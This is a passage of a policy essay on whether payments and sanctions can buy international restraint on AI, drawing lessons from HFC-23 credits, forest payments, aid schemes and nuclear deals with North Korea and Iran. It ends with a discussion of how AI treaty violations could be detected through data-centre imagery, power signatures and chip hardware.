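China's government also had a stake, since it took 65% of the revenue from the country's HFC-23 credits. It therefore had little reason to require factories by law to burn the gas at their own expense. The scheme's board cut the permitted waste rate to 1% in 2011, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. India ordered its factories to destroy the gas without payment in 2016.

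Atmospheric measurements showed record emissions of the gas in 2018, when reports from China and India implied that emissions should have fallen sharply. EIA, an environmental campaign group, says emissions are still far above what countries report. IISD, a Canadian research institute, described such discrepancies as one of the more contentious issues at the protocol's 2025 meeting. In November 2026, members could agree only to encourage voluntary sharing of measurements and ask for more scientific analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

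The Multilateral Fund now supports projects to control HFC-23 in Argentina and Mexico. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's technical advisory panel, also covers a possible investment in India. The fund pays for equipment and running costs, so a factory gains nothing by making more of the gas.

Countries can inflate baselines too. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed that most developing countries' HFC limits would depend partly on how much they used between 2020 and 2022. That gave companies four years' notice, and Chinese producers expanded to win larger quotas later, some of them selling at a loss. An AI agreement that announced a future baseline for computing power would encourage the same kind of expansion before the baseline was set.

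### Norway's payments for standing forests

Norway promised Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia about $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided emitting by clearing less forest. Brazil's baseline was its average deforestation from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres a year. Annual clearing had already fallen from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008, before Norway paid anything. Better satellite monitoring, policing and new reserves had all helped. Measured against the baseline, the reduction in emissions for 2008 alone was worth about $1.2 billion at the agreed rates, roughly as much as Norway paid over the next decade. Norway was therefore mainly paying for reductions Brazil had already made.

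Deforestation fell further, to about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, then rose again. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the money, and Norway suspended its payments. Deforestation kept rising, reaching 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president in 2023, Norway resumed its support, and by 2024 deforestation was less than half its 2021 level. The money may have helped Brazil's environmental agencies, but losing it didn't change Bolsonaro's policy.

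Guyana had so little deforestation that a baseline set at its own past rate would have earned it almost nothing. Norway agreed to a baseline halfway between that rate and a much higher international average, with deductions if clearing rose above a low limit. In a 2019 study, Anand Roopsind and colleagues compared Guyana with a weighted combination of similar countries. They estimated that the payments had reduced tree cover loss by 35%, and found that losses rose after the payments ended. This is the best evidence from the three agreements that money can change behaviour, but Guyana also had the smallest industry to restrain.

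Norway, the donor, was slow to pay Indonesia. In 2011 Indonesia stopped issuing new licences to clear certain forests, and in 2019 Norway agreed to make its first payment for results. Reviewers confirmed an emissions reduction of 11.2 million tonnes, worth $56 million. The two governments then spent more than a year arguing about how to transfer the money. In September 2021 Indonesia ended the agreement, complaining that Norway had not met its obligation to pay. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

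The newer Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in 2025, avoids baselines by paying for the forest that exists. It plans to pay about $4 a year for each hectare. *Building coalitions for climate transition and nature restoration* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that only countries losing less than 0.5% of their forest a year would qualify, and that new clearing would bring penalties. Countries that have always protected their forests can earn money too, but this means donors must also pay for forests that were never in danger.

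### Scores and health targets

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, selects countries that already govern well for its grants. A country must pass at least half of 20 indicators, most of them by scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes. It must also pass the corruption indicator and either the political rights or the civil liberties indicator. A country that qualifies can negotiate a large five-year grant.

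In 2012 Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher found that governments had fought corruption harder in the hope of qualifying for grants from the US Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC). The effect was strong soon after the United States announced the scheme, but weakened as countries became less sure when the money would come and how much they would get. MCC has also carried out its threats to cut off funding, ending Madagascar's grant after the 2009 coup and Mali's after the 2012 coup. As Svensson's model suggests, an agency can more easily cut off one country when others are waiting for the money.

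The Global Fund's health grants depend on measured progress, such as the number of patients receiving HIV treatment. Victoria Fan and colleagues examined 508 grants from 2003 to 2012. A better performance rating made a grant more likely to receive money in its later years, but the ratings were not associated with the amount. The threat of losing all later funding may have been real, but a mediocre programme had little financial reason to become a good one. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the ratings, which depended partly on officials' judgement and unpublished data.

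Payments per result can also distort the figures governments report. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, paid countries $20 for each additional child they immunised. In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official counts with household surveys. Governments had reported immunising 13.9 million additional children, but the researchers estimated 7.4 million from the surveys. Based on that estimate, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million.

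The World Bank has tried a milder reward since 2024. Its Framework for Financial Incentives offers middle-income countries extra lending and better terms for projects whose benefits cross borders. Suppose a disease-monitoring system costs 100, brings the country 90 in benefits and brings its neighbours 40. The country wouldn't build it unaided, but a concession worth more than 10 would make it worthwhile. The framework mostly rewards a government for choosing a project, and it is too new to show whether it has changed countries' choices. The Bank's list of global challenges includes digitalisation, so some AI projects might qualify, but AI safety is not a category of its own.

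### Promises after the aid cuts

Recipients also have to trust donors. *Foreign aid's commitment problem*, an AidData study drawing on more than 150 interviews with senior officials in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania, concludes that recipient governments and donors both have trouble keeping their promises to each other.

That trust suffered badly in 2025. The United States cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, whether or not recipients had met their terms, and closed the agency in July. It also began winding down most of MCC, though it later kept some programmes. The Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from health grants it had already agreed, because it couldn't count on donors to pay their pledges in time. Britain, France and Germany reduced their aid budgets too.

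The Global Environment Facility's budget has also shrunk. It received $5.3 billion in the previous funding round, and Global Government Forum's *Countries approve US$3.9bn funding package for environmental projects worldwide* (2026) reports $3.9 billion for the new four-year round. Even the Multilateral Fund has had trouble, although its budget has grown. Its budgets had averaged about $500 million for each three-year period, according to IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute. IISD's *Montreal Protocol concludes Multilateral Fund replenishment talks* (2022) reports $540 million for 2021–23, and IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports a record of nearly $1 billion for 2024–26.

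The protocol's advisers estimated that developing countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–29, according to meeting records from the Ozone Secretariat. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years. The leftover money partly supports an American complaint, reported by EIA, that the last budget had been too high. But a country planning to convert its factories now has less reason to count on the fund.

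A promised reward is worth less to a country that doubts the donors will pay. Suppose a country needs a reward worth at least 6 to join an agreement, and donors promise 10. If the country thinks there is an 80% chance that they will pay, the promise is worth 8 and it joins. At 50%, the promise is worth only 5 and it stays out. Bruegel describes a similar problem in climate finance as "an unproductive exchange of false promises", in which rich countries pretend to pay and poorer ones pretend to cut emissions. It recommends smaller coalitions of donors and recipients that are willing to commit.

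An AI fund could reassure recipient countries by placing the money with a neutral trustee before those countries changed their laws. The trustee would pay when independent inspectors confirmed the result. If a country failed, its share would go to other countries in the scheme, so donors couldn't save money by claiming that a country had failed. Donor governments short of cash would dislike setting aside money that early, but a country passing an unpopular law would have much better reason to believe the promise of payment.

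### What a fund for safer AI would have to measure

The HFC-23 credits suggest that funds should avoid paying for the removal of something the recipient can cheaply make more of. A fund that paid a laboratory for every dangerous model it deleted would encourage the laboratory to train more of them. Paying developers for each safety flaw they fixed would reward careless programming. If donors paid countries to report fewer accidents, the countries would probably leave some accidents unreported.

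A fund could instead pay the agreed cost of specific safety work, as the Multilateral Fund does. Donors can check the prices of inspectors' salaries, secure testing equipment and computing time for outside tests. The loss from delaying a product is much harder to estimate, because a company can exaggerate what its next model would have earned. Paying agreed costs would therefore work better for countries that need a regulator than for countries with leading laboratories.

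Donors would also want to know whether the regulator worked. They could measure the share of large training runs that received an outside test before release. They could also send investigators to try to rent computing power under false identities, and the government couldn't easily improve the results by changing its paperwork. If data centres refused 18 of 20 attempts one year and 9 of 20 the next, the fund would have a reason to reduce its payment.

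Independent checks like this are worth their cost. Budget records made a Ugandan grant for primary schools look successful in the 1990s. Svensson and a colleague then surveyed 250 schools and found that only 13% of the money had reached them. Scientists can compare countries' HFC-23 reports with the amount of the gas in the air. Nobody has a similar measure of all risky AI development, so a fund's managers would know how well the operators of registered data centres followed the rules but could miss hidden centres.

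It would also be hard to tell whether the fund had changed what a country did. A country might pass an AI law because of the fund, because voters wanted one, or because its exporters needed to satisfy European rules. If the fund couldn't afford to start everywhere at once, it could use a lottery to decide which eligible countries join first. Comparing those countries with the ones still waiting would show roughly what difference the money made, though with thirty or forty countries, it would detect only a large effect.

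### Whether a country could profit from a threat

A government might announce a large AI project with no safety rules and wait for donors to pay it to stop. If the announcement and preliminary work cost $5 million and the government hopes for $500 million, the threat is worth making with more than a 1% chance of success. Donors would find it hard to tell a bluff from a real plan. If twenty countries could make the same threat, paying $500 million to the first might encourage the others to demand a further $9.5 billion.

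Ecuador made a comparable offer in 2007, though with a good environmental case. President Rafael Correa proposed leaving the oil beneath part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was expected to earn. Donors had paid in only about $13 million by 2013, when he abandoned the plan and allowed drilling. A country threatening to build dangerous AI might raise more money, because other countries would have more reason to fear the result, but it would also risk sanctions.

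The fund could discourage threats by refusing to pay for cancelled projects. It would pay only the verified cost of standard safety measures and offer the same terms to countries that had never threatened anyone. The fund could also remove the advantage of starting a dangerous project by making annual payments, like those for standing forests, to every country that stayed below a limit on AI training. But most of that money would go to countries that never intended to exceed the limit.

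A cut-off date would also help, if donors chose one in the past. Refrigerator factories last for decades, so the ozone treaty could use the same date for years. But the chips in an AI data centre may be out of date in five years, and a country with no serious AI industry at the cut-off could have one soon afterwards. The fund could safely ignore a government that had only announced a project, but donors would be under great pressure to make an exception for one that had already installed 100,000 advanced chips and hired a research team.

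## Can rewards buy restraint on a technology with military value?

Nuclear weapons are the closest test of whether a reward can persuade a government to give up something it might want for its defence. Since the 1950s, governments have offered other countries reactors, fuel, oil, trade and military protection in return for not building nuclear weapons. Some of these offers worked, but two of the most carefully negotiated deals, with North Korea and Iran, collapsed.

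### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, these members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can share it promise to help. All members, including the five, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

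The IAEA can't punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto there, so any one of them can block action against a friendly country.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, notes that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member. That is a good record, but many members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. When Fuhrmann tested whether membership made countries less likely to start a weapons programme, the result depended on which of two lists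 of programme dates he used.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised disarmament but set no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, largely through agreements between Washington and Moscow. But Russia suspended its participation in the last of these agreements, New START, in 2023, and all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty are modernising their arsenals. The other members have little left to bargain with, because in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely beyond its original 25 years. Countries asked to renounce dangerous AI might reasonably insist on dated commitments from the countries leading in AI before signing anything permanent.

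### Technical help with few strings

The IAEA delivers some of the peaceful help through its technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and supplies equipment for cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management as well as nuclear power. Voluntary contributions fund most of the programme. Any IAEA member can apply, even if it has refused to sign the NPT, so India, Israel and Pakistan are all eligible.

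The programme is only loosely tied to compliance. The agency's board can suspend help to a country that breaks its inspection agreement, but it was to comply with Security Council sanctions that it froze or restricted 22 of Iran's 55 projects in 2007, more than four years after Iranian exiles exposed the country's secret facilities. Auditors for the US Congress reported in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US listed as sponsors of terrorism, had together received about $55 million over the previous decade or so. That is roughly $1.25 million a year each, far too little to change a decision about nuclear weapons even if the board had threatened to stop it.

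There is a reasonable case for tying this help only loosely to compliance. Cutting off radiotherapy equipment would hurt patients who had no part in a weapons programme, and the help gives dozens of countries a reason to support an agency whose inspections they might otherwise resent. Wasil and colleagues count the help among the incentives for taking part. It is probably better at keeping countries in the system than at making them obey its rules.

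### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that peaceful nuclear aid made weapons more likely. He studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of aid that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

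In an early version of the analysis, in his dissertation, Fuhrmann counted all the agreements that had entitled each country to nuclear help up to a given year, because a supplier can't take knowledge back. He used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the rate at which countries without a weapons programme start one. The model allowed for income, industry, alliances, rivalries and recent military disputes. Each additional agreement raised the rate by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its programme began according to one of the two lists. The eight added agreements, at a compounded 11% each, would have raised its rate by about 130%.

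Having a military rival raised the rate by 868%, so fear mattered far more than any single agreement. Still, some countries' work toward nuclear weapons can easily be traced to aid. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann describes how the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched uranium and equipment for handling radioactive material while the two were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly extracted plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

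A government that already wants a bomb may sign more agreements to prepare for one, in which case its pursuit of weapons would explain the aid. Fuhrmann tried to account for this and still found an effect. A second objection is that his count mixes very different kinds of help. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig had found that sensitive aid, such as a bomb design or a plant for making bomb material, helped countries acquire weapons, but found no such effect for ordinary civilian aid. He and other scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If Kroenig is right, suppliers can safely share most nuclear technology and need to guard only the sensitive part.

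The most detailed reply came from Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller looked at whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction, rather than at its agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, and countries without one at 0.20%, but these rates reflect only about four starts in the first group and eleven in the second. When Miller counted only operating reactors, countries that had them were slightly less likely to start a programme. Across nine statistical models, he found no clear effect in either direction, though with so few cases he could easily have missed a moderate one.

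Miller thinks a nuclear power programme makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder. The programme involves foreign suppliers, large buildings and inspectors, so other governments watch it closely. Miller's evidence includes 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Among assessments of countries with power reactors, 15% were underestimates, compared with 52% for the other countries. Countries seeking weapons were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had power reactors.

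A nuclear power programme also gives the supplier something to withdraw. At a 1977 meeting, Taiwanese officials discussed American demands to limit their nuclear work. Most thought Taiwan had to accept, because reactors would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States and Canada made similar threats to South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although Taiwan tried again in the 1980s until the United States stopped it. As Miller acknowledges, both countries also depended on the United States for defence, so the fuel was only part of the pressure.

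Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a reactor. These countries could gain trained scientists without depending on foreign fuel. A country with a working reactor had the knowledge too, but it could also lose electricity if its foreign supplier cut off the fuel.

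Nuclear suppliers have tried to exclude the most dangerous technology from the bargain. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make material for bombs, to countries that didn't already have it. The suppliers couldn't agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, so the Obama administration tried to write conditions into some of its bilateral agreements instead. Political interests often override such conditions. Fuhrmann found that countries gave nuclear aid mainly to strengthen alliances and to build ties with the enemies of their enemies. The United States imposed nuclear sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

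### Reactors and oil for North Korea's freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't tell the IAEA about its main reactors until 1992. The agency's analysis then suggested that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the site at Yongbyon, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

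North Korea agreed to freeze its working reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors it was still building. The United States promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors are harder to use for weapons, and these would have needed imported fuel. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

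The oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Republicans won control of both houses less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them considered the deal a reward for blackmail. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors. Construction of the first began only in 2002 and stopped the following year. The United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000.

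IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and confirmed that the freeze was holding. They also monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. But they couldn't search the rest of the country, and North Korea didn't have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced.

Each government says the other broke the agreement first. In October 2002, American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb, and said that North Korean officials had admitted it. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but the framework also committed North Korea to keep an earlier promise to South Korea not to enrich uranium. North Korea denied the admission and said the United States had already broken the agreement, because the reactors were years late, relations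 were still hostile, and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" instead of giving the promised assurance against nuclear attack. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant. The plant made the accusation more credible but couldn't show how far the work had gone by 2002.

The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in December 2002. Within weeks, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the NPT. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. By 2025, outside experts estimated that it had about 50 warheads.

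The deal still achieved something, since North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by one American estimate could have produced plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. The United States spent roughly $400 million on it, mostly for oil, a low price for an eight-year delay. But the fuel rods stayed in North Korea throughout, so the government could resume almost where it had left off.

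### Sanctions relief for Iran's limits

In Iran's case, the penalty came before the reward. After the exiles' revelations in 2002, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept limits on its nuclear programme, most of them lasting ten to fifteen years, in return for relief from these and other sanctions.

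Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. The main limits were on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20% (until January 2014) | 3.67% | 60% |
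| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg | Almost 10 tonnes |
| Time needed to enrich enough for one bomb | 2–3 months | About a year | Probably under two weeks |
| Inspectors' access | Mainly declared sites | Also centrifuge workshops and uranium mines | Mainly declared sites |

Iran had to limit its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016, and the relief began the same day. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled, and its economy grew by more than 12% the following year. But the United States kept its sanctions over missiles, terrorism and human rights, so most large Western banks stayed away. Iranian officials complained that Iran had received less than it was promised.

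President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, his administration argued that the deal didn't restrict the nuclear programme enough and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Critics also feared that Iran could still be working in secret. Iran replied that it had been keeping the agreement, that the United States had broken it, and that the text allowed Iran to reduce its own commitments in response. The inspectors' reports support Iran on who first broke a term. They had repeatedly found that Iran was within the main limits, and it stayed within them for another year.

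From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits one after another. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had stayed in the deal, but they couldn't replace what Iran had lost. The United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most of them cared more about the American market.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the attack began, and the agency can't establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains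 Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs.

Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which the agency has never inspected. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran cited security concerns and an American offer to pay for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). So when the deal collapsed, the other governments lost both the limits on the programme and much of their knowledge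 of it.

### Whether a reward can match the value of a weapon

An offer of reactors and oil will fail if a frightened government values a bomb more than the offer. A protector that reduces the danger may lower the bomb's value enough for the same offer to succeed, which is roughly what happened in Taiwan and South Korea. In North Korea's case, the United States was both the main enemy and the country making the offer, so every American threat made the bomb more valuable and the promised reactors less believable.

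Later events have made security promises harder to believe. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel, money and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has often cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons.

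A country that relies on an ally's defences might accept limits on its own most powerful AI systems if the ally shared the protection such systems give, such as warnings of cyberattacks. The United States and China have no such protector. Each can become safer only if the other shows restraint, and no amount of trade is a good substitute. Their nearest precedent is the series of treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, beginning with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each country gave up weapons without payment because the other did the same, and each could send inspectors to count what was left.

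### Rewards that add to the danger

Fuhrmann's results suggest that nuclear training and equipment are risky rewards, while Miller's suggest that fuel is a better one because a reactor needs more of it every year or two. This is a reason to offer countries hosted AI models instead of teaching their engineers to build their own.

Dependence on a supplier restrains only countries that accept it. When France planned its first power reactors, it chose a design that could produce plutonium for weapons without foreign supplies. Iran insisted on enriching its own uranium, partly because it didn't trust foreigners to keep selling it fuel. A government seriously considering military AI would probably treat hosted models the same way. It might use them in schools and hospitals while training its own models for the army.

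Suppliers can also learn about a buyer by selling to it openly, as they did with power reactors. Iraq built up its enrichment programme in the 1980s without a power programme, and American analysts underestimated it partly because they expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor. Refusing all AI cooperation with a suspect country could likewise leave other governments knowing less about its engineers, data centres and plans.

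### Promises that last one presidency

The United States changed its policy on both deals after a new president took office. Bill Clinton's government negotiated the Agreed Framework, and George W. Bush's government stopped the oil shipments. Barack Obama's government negotiated the Iran deal, and Donald Trump withdrew from it. Neither Clinton nor Obama had asked the Senate to approve the agreement as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds majority.

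If each presidential election has a one-in-four chance of bringing in a government that cancels a deal, the deal has about a 42% chance of surviving three elections. A country that expects even payments over twelve years should therefore discount the later ones heavily, and it has good reason to store its fuel rods or centrifuges instead of destroying them, in case the deal is cancelled.

A US president can restore sanctions with a signature, which makes the threat to punish cheating believable but also means that a country can lose its sanctions relief while complying. American permission to buy chips or use a hosted model has the same weakness. Adding more signatories may not help much, because US control of the dollar system was enough to undo what five other governments had promised Iran. The United States could probably do the same to an AI deal as long as other suppliers depend on its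 chip technology.

Ratification would make a promise somewhat safer, though American presidents have withdrawn from ratified arms treaties too. Matching each reward with a step that is equally hard to reverse might offer better protection. For example, a country could dismantle a training centre when it received a power station, but only pause its training runs in return for renewable access to models. If the deal broke down, neither government would have given up much more than the other.

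AI changes quickly, so some agreements might not need to last for decades. A two-year limit on the largest training runs could fit within one presidential term and might give safety researchers useful time.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes and could stop them by giving an order. Private companies develop most advanced AI systems and often disclose little about them, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A government that accepted a reward for restraint would have to restrict companies that might get none of the money. Those companies can lobby against the deal and move some of their work abroad.

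The nuclear industry often had commercial reasons to oppose nuclear weapons. After North Korea's 2006 test, officials in Japan's nuclear industry objected even to discussing a Japanese weapon, because it could have disrupted their plans for reprocessing fuel. A leading AI company has less reason to object to military work, since a defence contract can help pay for its next model. Companies with many foreign customers might still object if those customers threatened to leave.

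Commercial and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but power stations do not need uranium enriched to 90%, so Iran could accept a limit of 3.67% and still run one. An AI model that is better at finding faults in software is more valuable to both a bank and an army. Limiting its abilities would reduce the country's sales as well as its military strength, and the reward would have to make up for both.

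This overlap also makes it hard to define what a country is giving up. The NPT forbids most of its members to have nuclear explosives, a fairly clear category, yet countries have still argued for decades about enrichment. An AI agreement might limit computing power, particular abilities or military use. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but better algorithms can make a limit on it obsolete. A ban on military use would still allow a company to build the same model for civilian customers, and the army could start using it the day the agreement ended.

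The NPT was also mainly a bargain with countries that didn't have nuclear weapons. It let the five that had them keep them, so its record offers little evidence of whether a reward could have persuaded those five to stop. The treaty is a fair guide to what might keep a middle power from building frontier AI, but a poor guide to what might restrain the United States and China. Companies in both countries were already competing to build the most powerful models by 2023, when OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence.

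## Can AI violations be detected in time for a penalty to matter?

A company might finish a forbidden AI model within months, and a finished model is easy to copy. If inspectors discover it a year later, other countries can still impose a penalty, but the violator keeps the model. The chance of detection in the compliance condition should therefore be the chance that inspectors detect a violation before the model is finished. How easily they can do that depends on what they have to check.

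### What outsiders can check

| What the agreement covers | What an outsider can observe | Reliability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Published text, budgets, fines, court cases | High for the text, lower for enforcement | Days for the text, a year or more for enforcement |
| Large computing sites | Buildings, cooling equipment, chip deliveries | High for very large sites, poor for small ones | Weeks or months |
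| Training runs | Power use and chip records at monitored sites | Promising at known sites, none at unknown ones | Minutes to a day once equipment is in place |
| Test results | Scores and, with enough access, which model took the test | Fair for the model's identity, weak for its safety | Days or weeks |
| Released models | Answers from a hosted model, or the full weights of an open one | Good for the behaviour tested | From the day of release |

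Embassy staff can read a new licensing law the day a government publishes it, but they need longer to learn whether the regulator would refuse a licence. In a country with few AI developers, the regulator may never have reason to refuse one.

Large data centres are also fairly easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably show sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site of that size can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It could link 15.7 million chips to an owner, but that doesn't reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about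 a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites right away if governments let them in.

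Once inspectors know where a site is, they may be able to tell what it is doing from its electricity use. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day at an honest site. Combining a whole day's readings cut false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand and still caught at least 87% of the hardest runs to detect. In small experiments, hiding a run that well nearly doubled the computing power needed to train the model.

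These results come from simulated data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real one. Some ordinary computing has a similar rhythm. The meter also can't measure the size of a run, so an agreement that allowed small runs and banned large ones would also need other checks.

Readings that chips already produce can also provide evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used them to sort 152 computing jobs, and distinguished training from other work with high accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.2% for readings of this kind, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the disguised jobs that were hardest to identify. Inspectors would also have to trust readings from hardware that the operator controls.

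A more ambitious design puts a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to produce verifiable statements about how the chip has been used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says rival countries could trust the device only if they had all examined its design, jointly oversaw the factories, and had a register of chips without it. Inspectors could take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of sampling at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10%.

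None of these methods is ready to use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think monitoring equipment placed outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. They judged that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

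Using several detection methods together would make violations more likely to be caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches: security features in chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each approach had a 30% chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88%.

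### Why test scores make a weak condition for payment

A fund might want to encourage safer models by paying developers whose models pass a safety test. Suppose it pays $10 million for a pass. Removing a dangerous ability costs the developer $8 million, while training the model to handle the test's particular questions costs $1 million. A developer that removes the ability makes $2 million, and one that only trains for the test makes $9 million. The fund would have the same problem as Gavi, which paid for millions of immunisations that didn't show up in surveys.

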